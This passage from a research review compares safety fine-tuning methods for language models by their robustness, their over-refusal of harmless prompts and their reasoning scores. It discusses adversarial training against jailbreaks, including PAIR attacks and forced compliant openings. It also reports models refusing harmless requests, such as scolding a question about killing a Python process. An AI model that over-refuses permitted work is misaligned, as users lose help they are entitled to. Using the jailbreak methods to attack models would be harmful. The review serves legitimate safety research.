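On Qwen3-0.6B, self-distillation beat plain ThinkSafe by 1.7 points of reasoning accuracy in Lee and colleagues' tests, and OPSA beat it by 3.7 points in Fu and colleagues' tests. The second gap is most likely larger because ThinkSafe did more damage to reasoning there, which left another method more room to do better. With full fine-tuning, ThinkSafe lowered reasoning accuracy by an average of 3.5 points on the five models that Fu and colleagues tested. With LoRA, the same five models gained an average of 0.9 points, although on a different set of benchmarks.

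The choice of benchmarks also matters. OPSA's lead on Qwen3-0.6B was about 2 points on both GSM8K and MATH500, which is close to Lee and colleagues' overall figure. The rest of its lead came from GPQA and the coding benchmark HumanEval, and Lee and colleagues did not test coding.

The two forms of self-distillation also differ. Lee and colleagues used reverse KL alone, a simple refusal instruction that they had not selected by flip rate, and no instruction on harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues also cut off answers at 4,096 tokens, while Lee and colleagues allowed 32,768 in their reasoning tests. A short limit could penalise models that write long solutions, but it probably had little effect, because the original models scored 2 to 5 points higher on MATH500 under the short limit than under the long one.

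### A third group's results

Both of these papers report that their own method works best, as researchers usually do. Liu and colleagues compared ThinkSafe and OPSA while promoting a third method, so they had less reason to favour either. They measured over-refusal as the average of XSTest and OKTest, another set of harmless prompts. Their reasoning score covers mathematics, science and coding. All figures are percentages.

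| Model | Safe responses: ThinkSafe | OPSA | Harmless prompts refused: ThinkSafe | OPSA | Reasoning: before | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 79.46 | 88.71 | 2.62 | 10.60 | 62.79 | 60.25 | 59.94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.04 | 96.67 | 2.80 | 6.40 | 74.65 | 74.08 | 73.55 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 70.39 | 93.43 | 4.20 | 12.60 | 66.66 | 64.75 | 65.67 |

OPSA was safer on all three models, but it also refused more harmless prompts, mostly on OKTest. Its reasoning advantage disappeared, as it scored slightly lower on two models and slightly higher on the third. These results contradict the claim that OPSA generally reduces over-refusal, though they agree with Fu and colleagues' result for Qwen3-1.7B.

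Plain self-distillation came between ThinkSafe and OPSA in both safety and over-refusal on every model. Much of the difference in over-refusal may therefore depend on how strongly each method taught the model to refuse, as in Irpan and colleagues' experiments with stale refusals.

On Qwen3-1.7B, STAR-1 produced 88.3% safe responses, almost the same as OPSA, so their refusals of harmless prompts can be compared directly. STAR-1 refused 22.8% of these prompts and OPSA refused 10.6%. The pattern was similar on R1-Distill-7B, where STAR-1 refused 29.2% and OPSA refused 12.6%. But STAR-1 trains on text from a larger model. On Qwen3-4B, ThinkSafe and STAR-1 were about equally safe and both train on fixed text, yet ThinkSafe refused only 2.8% of harmless prompts while STAR-1 refused 13.2%. So the gap between OPSA and STAR-1 may depend more on which model wrote the target than on the loss.

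On Qwen3-4B, ThinkSafe and plain self-distillation reached similar safety, with 93.0% and 94.2% safe responses respectively. Their over-refusal rates were 2.8% and 4.0%, and their reasoning scores were 74.1% and 73.9%. With the source and the level of safety roughly constant, matching the distribution made almost no difference.

### Learning from a written policy

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, applied self-distillation to a written safety policy. A strong language model reads the policy and writes harmful requests that would violate it. A filter then keeps the requests where the policy changes the student's behaviour most. It scores each request by how much more probability the student assigns to its own response than to the response it would give with the policy in its prompt. The student then trains on its current responses, using reverse KL to match a teacher that has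 the policy in its prompt. The teacher is a slowly updated average of the student's past weights, whereas the teacher in OPSA is frozen.

They report the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model answered fully, so higher is better.

| Model | Before | Policy in the prompt | Fine-tuning on fixed responses | GRPO with the policy | PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.0 | 68.8 | 73.2 | 79.4 | 90.0 |
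| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.4 | 85.2 | 81.6 | 82.0 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 86.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.8 | 71.2 | 67.2 | – | 87.6 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, PolicyAlign's 88.8% also beat two other reinforcement learning methods, AlphaAlign (84.0%) and NSPO (84.8%). PolicyAlign had the lowest average rate of harmful responses on every model, so weaker safety training does not explain the result. Fine-tuning on fixed responses also hurt capability much more than PolicyAlign did. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score from 53.4% to 40.4%, whereas PolicyAlign raised it to 54.2%. In finance, the share of harmless questions the model answered fully fell from 99.9% to 85.6% after fine-tuning on fixed responses, but only to 99.3% after PolicyAlign.

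These differences are large, but the fixed responses came from the outside model that had written the harmful requests, so the source of the target changed along with the loss and the trajectories. Wu and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on its own stored responses to the policy, which would have separated the effect of the source from that of the other two.

Like PolicyAlign, GRPO is on-policy, but it uses a reward instead of a teacher. On Qwen2.5-7B, it preserved capability almost as well as PolicyAlign (the average was 43.8% before training, 43.6% after GRPO and 44.6% after PolicyAlign), but it caused about as much over-refusal as fine-tuning. Training on the student's own responses may therefore be enough to protect capability, while over-refusal may depend more on the target or reward.

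PolicyAlign also caused less over-refusal than putting the policy in the prompt, which is how its teacher starts out. On Llama-3.2-3B, the model answered 68.8% of XSTest's safe prompts with the policy in its prompt and 90.0% after training. Wu and colleagues trained only on harmful requests, and for just 50 steps, so the student never had to match the teacher's answers to harmless prompts. A student that copied its teacher on every kind of prompt would have picked up the teacher's over-refusal.

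## What happens when refusals are trained against adversarial prompts?

The usual defence against jailbreaks is adversarial training. Developers attack the current model, collect the prompts that get through and train the model to refuse them, often over several rounds. Each prompt needs a training target, and two methods from 2026 use very different ones. Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) uses a stock refusal. Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), from Akhondzadeh and colleagues, uses the probabilities that a copy of the model produces when given the request without the attack.

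### How the two losses work

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, designed DAT to cover a wider range of attacks. They start from stored harmful responses, use a second language model to generate prompts that could lead to each one, and keep the 16 most effective prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours. During training they also shift the model's internal representation of each prompt to make the harmful response more likely. Write x̃ for the attacked prompt, s for the stock refusal and h for the harmful response. The loss is

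L = −a log p(s | x̃) + b log p(h | x̃) + c KL(p₀‖p).

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on a rigid target, and the second penalises harmful text. The third anchors the model to p₀, the model before training, on ordinary, benign chat prompts. For Qwen2.5-14B, the weights a, b and c are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.25.

DAT builds on *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024), which always used "Sorry, I can't do that" as the safe answer. That method limited the first two terms so that training could not push either one too far. Hu and colleagues removed the limits because the models became more robust without them. Without the limits, the penalty keeps lowering the probability of harmful text even when it is already close to zero.

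In ASD, the student writes a response to the attacked prompt, and the teacher, which sees only the plain request, scores it. At position t, let p_t be the student's next-token distribution and q_t the teacher's, both following the same response so far. The loss for a response of T tokens is essentially the average reverse KL,

L_h = (1/T) Σ_t KL(p_t‖q_t).

To save memory, each KL term treats the teacher's 100 most likely tokens separately and groups the rest together. The loss on attacked prompts includes only responses that an automatic judge scores as harmful, so a student that already refuses an attacked prompt is not trained further on it. A benign anchor applies the same kind of loss to the student's responses to harmless prompts, with teacher and student given the same prompt.

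After each round, Akhondzadeh and colleagues attack the trained model again and use it as both the next student and the next teacher. ASD's anchor therefore keeps the student close to the previous round's model, while DAT's always uses the original model as its reference. If the model starts to over-refuse in one round, the next round's anchor tends to preserve that behaviour. They ran five rounds on Qwen2.5-14B and report the seventh round on Llama-3-8B, where they also instructed the teacher to refuse.

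Both methods made the models much harder to attack. Before training, at least one attack succeeded on each of 100 new harmful requests for both models. This fell to 44 requests for Qwen and 47 for Llama after DAT, and to 14 for Qwen and 8 for Llama after ASD. The gap between the methods depends heavily on PAIR, the attack that keeps rewriting the prompt. PAIR succeeded on 35 requests against the DAT-trained Qwen model in these tests, but on none in Hu and colleagues' own tests, where the overall figure was 18, not 44.

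### What each loss leaves undetermined

Akhondzadeh and colleagues give a theoretical reason for preferring ASD. Let r(x̃, w) be the probability that a model ends up refusing the attacked prompt x̃ after writing the opening w. If w begins a compliant answer, r is the probability that the model still refuses.

Their first proposition concerns openings that the training texts never reach. If w is such an opening, two models can have exactly the same loss even though one always recovers after w (r(x̃, w) = 1) and the other never does (r(x̃, w) = 0). The models' overall refusal rates differ by at most the probability of writing w. If that probability is 1%, an ordinary test would find refusal rates within one percentage point of each other.

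DAT's penalty evaluates the model partway through harmful text, but only for one token at each position. The second proposition shows that this doesn't determine whether the model recovers. The model can avoid the penalised token by switching to a refusal or by choosing a different word and continuing to comply, and both reduce the penalty equally.

The third proposition covers the quantity that ASD approximates. Let P be the student's distribution over everything it might write after w, given the attacked prompt, and Q the teacher's, given the plain request x. With K(w) = KL(P‖Q),

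|r_student(x̃, w) − r_teacher(x, w)| ≤ √(K(w)/2).

Lee and colleagues use the same inequality to bound changes in benchmark scores. If the teacher recovers 90% of the time and K(w) is 0.08 nats, the student must recover at least 70% of the time. The inequality also caps the student's recovery rate, so if the teacher recovers only 10% of the time, a student with the same K(w) can recover at most 30% of the time.

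The first two propositions assume that a model can change its predictions after one opening without affecting its predictions after another. Real networks share weights across openings, so training on a stock refusal may improve recovery anyway. ASD's loss is also weaker than K(w), because it averages over tokens, groups rare tokens and excludes responses that the judge labels safe.

Minimising the full K(w) might not be wise either. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, compared losses on whole responses with losses on individual tokens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to match Qwen3-8B, which refused 17.5% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. The student refused nearly all of them when trained with reverse KL over whole responses, but not when trained with the token-level losses. They show that the whole-response loss favours openings after which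 the student and teacher already agree, even if the teacher would rarely choose those openings. The two probably agree closely once a refusal has begun, because refusals are short and predictable. ASD uses the token-level form of the loss.

None of these propositions covers harmless prompts, where the reasoning behind the first also applies to ASD. In the Qwen experiments, ASD trained the model on harmful requests with attacks applied and on ordinary chat prompts. A question about killing a Python process belongs to neither group, so the loss does not determine whether the model answers it.

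### Which refusals become more likely

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested whether a model had learned to refuse in general or to repeat one sentence. They scored fixed texts as replies to 26 plain harmful requests, taking the average log-probability per token over the first 16 tokens and subtracting the original model's score. The texts were the model's own most frequent refusals, the usual refusals of other models, 24 generic refusals written by Qwen2.5-14B, and harmful answers from the original model. The table gives the changes in nats per token.

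| Model | Own refusals | Other models' refusals | Generic refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DAT | +4.03 | −32.8 | −45.5 | −105.8 |
| Qwen, ASD | +1.04 | +1.59 | +0.75 | −0.83 |
| Llama, DAT | +2.78 | −6.18 | −9.60 | −23.3 |
| Llama, plain fine-tuning | +0.63 | −0.35 | −0.48 | −0.60 |
| Llama, ASD | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.23 | −0.26 |

After DAT, Qwen's own stock refusal became about 56 times as likely per token, while generic refusals became less likely by a factor of more than 10¹⁹. After ASD, every kind of refusal became more likely for both models. This matches the pattern in the four-token example.

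However, the rigid target is probably not the main reason for DAT's very large figures. The plain fine-tuning run on Llama is a useful control because it has no penalty on harmful text and trains with cross-entropy on the teacher's stored answers to the plain requests. It also made generic refusals less likely, but by only a twentieth as much as DAT did. DAT's unlimited penalty on harmful text may account for most of the difference, although DAT also used a learning rate ten times higher and a different set of attacks.

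The control supports the idea that fixed text favours some refusals over others, but the effect is far smaller than one would infer from the DAT figures. After a single round of ASD with the same settings, the three kinds of refusal changed by between 0.00 and +0.08, so the contrast in direction holds, but ASD had barely changed the model by then. Two more rounds of plain fine-tuning removed the gain for the model's own refusals (+0.01, then −0.19), while generic refusals stayed about half a nat below the original. Each figure comes from one training run.

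### Variety and recovery

The models' responses show the same contrast. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to each of the 100 harmful requests, or 100,000 per model. The original Qwen model gave 99,699 distinct responses, compared with 268 after DAT and 99,981 after ASD. After DAT, 99.66% of Qwen's responses were the same single sentence. Llama gave 161 distinct responses after DAT and 72,999 after ASD.

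They then tested recovery by making Qwen continue from the first few tokens of 59 compliant answers. With no forced opening, both trained models almost always refused. After eight forced tokens, the DAT-trained model no longer refused directly, while the ASD-trained model still did in a substantial share of cases. In one example, the ASD-trained model began to provide a harmful program, then wrote "Just kidding" and explained that the request was illegal. The DAT-trained model complied only occasionally, but its output often stopped early or repeated one token. The first proposition would allow this, since the loss never specified what should follow a compliant opening. Other researchers have linked failures like these to safety training that mostly changes a response's first few tokens.

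On Llama, ASD had no such advantage. After eight forced tokens, both models complied 9% of the time. The DAT-trained model refused explicitly more often (16%, against 6% for ASD), though its output still often broke down. The "refuse" label depends on a list of set phrases, so it misses responses that change the subject or correct the request. Even so, matching the teacher's probabilities did not reliably produce more explicit recovery.

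### More refusals of harmless prompts

On Qwen, DAT did better than ASD on XSTest, the opposite of what we would expect if rigid targets were the main cause of over-refusal. The table gives the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts that each model answered, and its accuracy on MMLU and on the two parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Model | XSTest answered | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
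|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 84.0 | 78.9 | 85.8 | 60.4 |
| Qwen, DAT | 50.0 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen, ASD | 31.2 | 78.2 | 84.3 | 59.2 |
| Llama, original | 80.0 | 63.8 | 81.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama, DAT | 42.4 | 63.1 | 80.9 | 51.7 |
| Llama, ASD | 44.0 | 63.3 | 81.9 | 52.2 |

ASD preserved accuracy slightly better on both models, but Qwen answered fewer than a third of the safe prompts after ASD. On Llama, the two methods differed by four prompts out of 250.

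Qwen refused more often after ASD than after DAT in eight of XSTest's ten categories. On prompts that harmlessly use words with a second, violent meaning, it refused 8% before training, 20% after DAT and 68% after ASD. On prompts with figurative language, the rates were 4%, 28% and 64%. Each category has 25 prompts, so one prompt changes the rate by 4 points, but these gaps are much larger. Alarming words still seem to trigger refusals, although the model no longer refuses with a fixed sentence.

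The Qwen models also differed in how they refused. The DAT-trained model gave 112 flat refusals and 11 indirect ones, while the ASD-trained model gave 1 flat refusal and 169 indirect ones. Some of the indirect refusals contained part of the answer. For example, the ASD-trained model called a question about terminating a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands. Counting only flat refusals would make DAT look far worse, with refusals on 45% of the safe prompts compared with less than 1% for ASD. But that count would leave out responses that scold the user before helping or help only in part, which are also a change for the worse.

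The small losses on MMLU and ARC don't show that the models remained useful in conversation. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that these benchmarks are normally run without chat formatting, and that ARC only compares the probabilities of possible answers. A model can therefore score well on them and still refuse most requests in chat. They found that one earlier adversarially trained model refused "Tell me a story" but accepted the same request when it began with "Could you please". Its training data had phrased harmful requests as direct commands.

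DAT also increased over-refusal in other tests, though by varying amounts. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it on OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. After DAT, the refusal rate rose from 5.6% to 15.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 10.0% to 27.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 1.2% to 3.3% on Mistral-7B. Average accuracy on three capability benchmarks fell by 3.6 points on Qwen and by less than a point on the other two. Four other adversarial methods that train on refusal text led to refusal rates between 19.5% and 38.4% on Llama, so the way a method constructs its attacks can greatly affect over-refusal even when the kind of target stays the same.

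Hu and colleagues' own results suggest the same. In their tests, Llama answered 66.0% of XSTest's safe prompts before training and 46.4% after DAT. When they left out the shifts to the prompt's internal representation, it answered 53.6%, but one of the other attacks then succeeded on 88% of requests.

### Comparisons that change less

DAT and ASD differ in almost every respect, so the Qwen result can't show that distillation causes over-refusal. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' plain fine-tuning run on Llama is a closer comparison, because its refusals come from the same teacher as ASD's. Both methods include a benign anchor. Without it, the models refused nearly every safe prompt after one round. The table shows the number of harmful requests, out of 100, for which at least one attack succeeded, and the percentage of safe XSTest prompts the models answered.

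| Llama-3-8B | Harmful requests broken | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, round 1 | 51 | 40.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning, round 2 | 42 | 6.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning, round 3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| ASD with the same settings, round 1 | 98 | 75.6 |
| ASD main run, round 3 | 34 | 60.0 |
| ASD main run, round 7 | 8 | 44.0 |

With the same settings, the first round of ASD kept far more helpfulness than plain fine-tuning but gave almost no protection. In the main run, three rounds of ASD made the model somewhat safer than two rounds of plain fine-tuning did, and it answered 60.0% of the safe prompts, compared with 6.8% after plain fine-tuning. This is the strongest result in favour of the distillation-style target, but the main run also used a lower learning rate and gave the teacher an instruction. Half of its anchor prompts were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the same kind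 of prompt that XSTest contains. The Qwen run had no such prompts in its anchor, and after three rounds it answered only 25.6% of XSTest.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison, without DAT's penalty, in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. In their method, as in ASD, the student responds to a jailbreak, and a frozen copy of the model, given only the plain request, scores that response. They compared this with Irpan and colleagues' method, which trains the student on the frozen copy's stored answers. They trained models with both methods on 100 harmful requests and their jailbroken versions.

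Training on stored answers and on-policy training made gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, about equally robust, but the stored answers caused significantly more over-refusal. They also reduced accuracy to single digits on science questions, instruction following and mathematics, while on-policy training preserved much more of it. Because the source of the target and the level of robustness were roughly the same for both methods, this is good evidence against using stored answers, at least for this model. The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from matching probabilities and how much came from training on the student's current responses.

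### Variety without helpfulness

Another experiment by Akhondzadeh and colleagues shows why varied refusals and low over-refusal need separate tests. They applied two rounds of ASD to the Qwen model already trained with DAT. Its refusals became even more uniform, with 77 distinct responses in 100,000, presumably because the teacher model had one stock refusal. It answered 35.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, close to the 31.2% for the model trained only with ASD, whose responses almost never repeated. On Llama, DAT and ASD also led to nearly equal over-refusal, although the variety of their refusals differed greatly.

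This does not contradict Kim and Kim, who found that using 15 refusal statements instead of one reduced over-refusal when nothing else changed. A model can word its refusals in many ways and still refuse harmless prompts. ASD raises the probability of many refusals at once, and if that increase spreads to harmless prompts with similar wording, the model will refuse those too.

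## Does the treatment of harmless prompts matter more than the refusal target?

ASD made Qwen refuse most of XSTest's safe prompts, even though its refusals were varied and came from the model itself. The benign anchor in that run used only ordinary chat prompts. An anchor can stop refusals from spreading to harmless prompts, but how well it works depends on its loss, the text the loss is computed on, and the prompts the developer picks.

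### Three kinds of anchor

The simplest anchor adds harmless prompts with ordinary answers to the training data and applies cross-entropy to them. A second kind also uses stored answers, but the student learns to match the reference model's probabilities at each token instead of imitating the text. In the third kind, which ASD uses, the student generates its own answer to the harmless prompt, then learns to match the reference model's probabilities at each token of that answer.

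Suppose the reference model begins its advice on boiling an egg with "Place" 60% of the time and "To" 40% of the time. Refusal training has moved the student to 50% for "Place", 30% for "To" and 20% for "Sorry". Forward KL gives logit gradients of −0.10, −0.10 and 0.20, so a training step raises both good openings and lowers "Sorry". Cross-entropy on the reference model's most likely answer gives −0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. It has the same gradient on "Sorry", but it also lowers "To", and continues to do so after the student has stopped saying "Sorry". This kind of anchor is therefore a rigid target on harmless prompts. Training on answers sampled from the reference model avoids the problem on average, but with sampling noise.

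If the student starts a helpful answer and then adds a warning that appears in none of the stored answers, only the third kind gives it direct feedback.

In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) reverse the usual arrangement. They make KL to a helpful but unsafe model on harmless prompts the main objective, and treat refusal of harmful prompts as a constraint.

### One round with and without an anchor

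Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for one round with ASD or plain fine-tuning, each with and without an anchor. All four runs used the same attacks. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests had at least one successful attack, along with two percentages.

| Llama-3-8B | Harmful requests broken | XSTest answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 80.0 | 63.8 |
| ASD with anchor | 98 | 75.6 | 63.9 |
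| ASD without anchor | 1 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| Fine-tuning with anchor | 51 | 40.4 | 63.9 |
| Fine-tuning without anchor | 4 | 1.2 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning with anchor, three rounds | 2 | 3.6 | 63.5 |

Without an anchor, the choice of refusal target barely affected over-refusal, because both models refused practically everything. MMLU scores hardly changed, even for the model that refused all 250 safe prompts.

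When both models were trained with an anchor, the ASD model answered 35 points more of XSTest than the fine-tuned one, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues decline to rank the two objectives on this evidence. The models differed greatly in robustness, and their anchors differed too. Fine-tuning used a rigid anchor, cross-entropy on the teacher's most likely answers, while ASD matched probabilities along the student's own responses. A fair comparison of the objectives would need models that are equally robust.

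By the third round of fine-tuning, the anchored model refused almost as many safe prompts as the unanchored model had after one round, so the fine-tuning anchor seems to have only delayed over-refusal.

ASD's anchor cancelled nearly all of the safety gained in that round. The average log-probability of harmful answers fell by 0.77 nats per token without the anchor, but by only 0.04 with it. For fine-tuning, it fell by 0.96 without an anchor and 0.60 with one.

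In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) found the same dependence on harmless prompts with a different distillation method. They trained OLMo-2-7B to behave consistently when a prompt is split into tokens in unusual ways, using forward KL to match the probabilities of a frozen copy that reads the prompt split normally. This distillation-style target did not prevent over-refusal when they trained on harmful prompts alone, and the model refused 61.4% of XSTest's safe prompts and 46.5% of ordinary instructions. With the same loss and a mixture in which just over a quarter of the prompts were harmful, it refused 9.7% and 2.8%, close to the 6.5% and 3.0% before training.

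PolicyAlign is a counterexample, because it trained only on harmful requests and still caused little over-refusal. Its runs were short and its requests carefully filtered, so training under those conditions may not need harmless prompts as an anchor.

### Whose answers the anchor follows

*Safety for Whom?*, a study of political persuasion by López-Ávila and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on harmless data. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for propaganda and targeted manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same elections and policies. They used an added instruction to have the model generate its own refusals, then trained it on them with cross-entropy. For every harmless prompt, they minimised forward KL divergence to the original model.

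Training on refusals alone worked very well by the usual safety measures. After four epochs, refusal of persuasion requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But as mentioned earlier, the same model also came to refuse 74% of XSTest's safe prompts.

They then added about 5,000 harmless prompts from SafeChain, with either SafeChain's external answers or Qwen3-8B's own. At the fourth epoch, the model refused 15.2% of XSTest with the external answers and 5.2% with its own. With another version of the refusal data, the figures were 25.2% and 4.4%. In a separate check, changing the random seed moved XSTest refusal by up to 8 points, so the 10-point gap is only slightly larger than chance might produce, but the 20.8-point gap is far larger.

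Both cases used KL to the same reference model as the loss. The external answers only supplied the prefixes at which the student had to match the reference model's probabilities. The prefix at the first token is the same whichever answer follows, so the difference must come from later positions. Qwen3-8B reasons before it answers, and it may decide whether to refuse partway through that reasoning. An anchor along its own reasoning covers the points where it would make that decision, whereas another model's reasoning includes many points that Qwen would rarely reach.

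Verification also changed. López-Ávila and colleagues kept the model's own answers only if an automatic classifier classified them as non-refusals, but they did not check the external answers. The set of own answers has only 46 fewer prompts, so the filter probably removed few answers. But some external answers may have been refusals, and KL along a refusal does not help keep the model answering. López-Ávila and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to either factor alone.

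Wolf and colleagues made a similar comparison for cross-entropy anchors. Two of their runs used refusals from the frozen model and differed only in whether the answers to harmless prompts came from the Alpaca data set or from the frozen model. The model trained on Alpaca answers refused 23.5% of XSTest prompts, against 8.1% for the other. However, repeating the Alpaca run with two more seeds gave 9.2% and 11.0%, so most of that gap may be due to chance. The effect on capability was clearer. The Alpaca run lost more accuracy on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval than any run that used the model's own behaviour as its target, and on IFEval it lost more than three times as much as any of them.

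Training a model on its own answers also preserves its existing over-refusal. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that refused 17.5% of the time when harmless requests were framed like jailbreaks. The remedy was to sample four responses per prompt and train on one that was not a refusal, which was available for 91% of the prompts. If every prompt had the same 17.5% chance of refusal, all four responses would be refusals for about 0.1% of prompts, not 9%, so the model must refuse certain prompts consistently. The filter drops those prompts, even though they are where the model most needs correcting. Similarly, a KL anchor can hold over-refusal at the reference model's level but does not push it lower.

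### What ordinary chat leaves out

The spillover formula suggests that an anchor protects a harmless prompt better when it contains prompts strongly coupled to that prompt. Suppose a training step raises the "Sorry" logit by 1 on a harmful prompt and by 0.8 on a strongly coupled prompt that sounds alarming but is harmless. If an anchor step then lowers the logit by 1 on a question about boiling an egg, and that question's coupling to the alarming prompt is 0.1, the logit on the alarming prompt falls by only 0.1. An anchor prompt with a coupling of 0.7 would reverse most of the increase, but it would probably be coupled to the harmful prompt too, and so undo some of the intended refusal. These numbers are only an illustration, but Lu and colleagues did measure strong coupling between toxic and alarming prompts.

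*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. GPT-4o rewrote each harmful training request to remove only the harmful part, so a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of it legally. An uncensored Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. It still refused 71.4% when the harmless examples were given 80% of the weight in the loss.

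They then compared about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless examples based on the rewritten requests. They used ordinary fine-tuning on refusals and, separately, reinforcement learning with a rule that checks whether a response is harmful. The table shows the percentage refused on general user questions (Koala), school arithmetic (GSM8K), database questions (SQL-1K) and the hardest part of OR-Bench. The last column shows the percentage of harmful SorryBench requests the model did not refuse.

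| Training and harmless data | Koala | GSM8K | SQL-1K | OR-Bench | SorryBench not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 16.8 | 85.7 |
| Fine-tuning, Alpaca | 57.2 | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuning, rewritten requests | 21.1 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 59.2 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, Alpaca | 6.7 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 98.5 | 8.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewritten requests | 4.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 57.1 | 25.3 |

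The rewritten requests reduced over-refusal far more than ordinary examples did, even though there were ninety times as many ordinary examples. But Xue and colleagues' result is extreme, since their model refused nearly all arithmetic problems after fine-tuning with Alpaca. Lu and colleagues used a similar amount of ordinary data and saw far less over-refusal, so something else in Xue and colleagues' setup probably made the refusals spread unusually far.

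A further test supports the idea that closeness to the original requests is what matters. Xue and colleagues loosened the rewritten requests by dropping some of the original details. Refusal on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6% with these looser versions in the anchor, and to 60.3% with the loosest, about the same as with Alpaca.

López-Ávila and colleagues also paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the refugee policy of 2020, and the harmful one asks for an argument that its enforcement was malicious. When they added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts from these pairs to the anchor, refusal of new harmless prompts of this kind fell from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusal of their harmful counterparts fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. On a second model, R1-Distill-7B, training on a version of this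 data also cut refusal of the harmless prompts, from 82.0% to 28.7% by the twelfth epoch.

This improvement did not extend to XSTest. In the matching experiment on Qwen3-8B, refusals of the harmless halves fell from 53.0% to 4.6%, but the model refused 13.2% of XSTest both with and without the pairs. An anchor on political questions evidently does little to prevent refusals of unrelated harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process.

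To address that problem, López-Ávila and colleagues generated 11,955 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, and training on them sharply lowered refusal on XSTest. But their 18 prompt types include close equivalents of all ten XSTest types, such as figurative language, historical events and the privacy of fictional characters. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to answer such prompts, but weaker evidence that it will answer harmless prompts with kinds of alarming wording missing from its anchor.

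### The cost in safety

Political refusals had improved safety on other topics, but most of that improvement disappeared once López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless data. The table shows percentages averaged over two seeds at the twelfth epoch. The third column covers the harmless half of each political pair.

| Training data (Qwen3-8B) | Persuasion refused | XSTest refused | Harmless political prompts refused | Unsafe on general benchmarks |
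|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 2.0 | – | 26.3 |
| Refusals only | 83.6 | 70.0 | 63.6 | 0.2 |
| Refusals, own harmless answers | 76.0 | 3.0 | 31.0 | 20.6 |
| Refusals, external harmless answers, paired prompts | 74.8 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 19.0 |

The refusals-only run included about 8,000 more refusals, which may explain some of its lead on persuasion. The extra refusals can hardly explain the last column, where the anchored models were nearly as unsafe as the original on weapons, fraud and similar topics, even though they still refused three-quarters of persuasion requests.

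Whether this is a drawback depends on the aim. López-Ávila and colleagues wanted to teach a narrow boundary, and a model that refuses propaganda and otherwise behaves as before is close to that goal. The first model's near-perfect safety was mostly a by-product of refusing too much. A developer who wants general safety would have to include harmful prompts from every relevant topic, because the anchor limits changes in behaviour that the refusals do not cover directly.

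The same trade-off appears when only the proportions change. *DataRx* (2026) reports that when three models learned school arithmetic with varying amounts of safety data mixed in, safer mixtures generally led to more refusals on XSTest. But more safety data did not always help, and with one data set the share of successful attacks sometimes rose again. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports that among 15 mixtures, with 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and 600 to 1,400 examples aimed at over-refusal, the best balance was 1,200 of each. López-Ávila and colleagues used about one harmless example for every six refusals in their simpler mixtures, so there seems to be no standard ratio.

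### The same harmless data with different refusal training

The refusal target still matters. When Kim and Kim kept the harmless data fixed, leaving the stock statement out of the refusals cut over-refusal by 24 to 32 points. This effect is large, but smaller than the 76-point difference ASD's anchor made on Llama or the 52-point difference harmless prompts made in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. The comparison slightly understates the target's importance, because removing all harmless data, which few developers would do, is a more drastic change than rewording a refusal.

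In Xue and colleagues' results, fine-tuning with the rewritten requests and reinforcement learning with Alpaca left the model about equally safe on SorryBench (8.0% and 8.2% not refused). The fine-tuning run changed the harmless data, while the reinforcement learning run changed the training method, removing the fixed refusal text and adding a KL penalty towards the reference model. Reinforcement learning did better on general user questions, refusing 6.7% compared with 21.1%. It did worse on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts sound harmful, refusing 98.5% compared with 59.2%.

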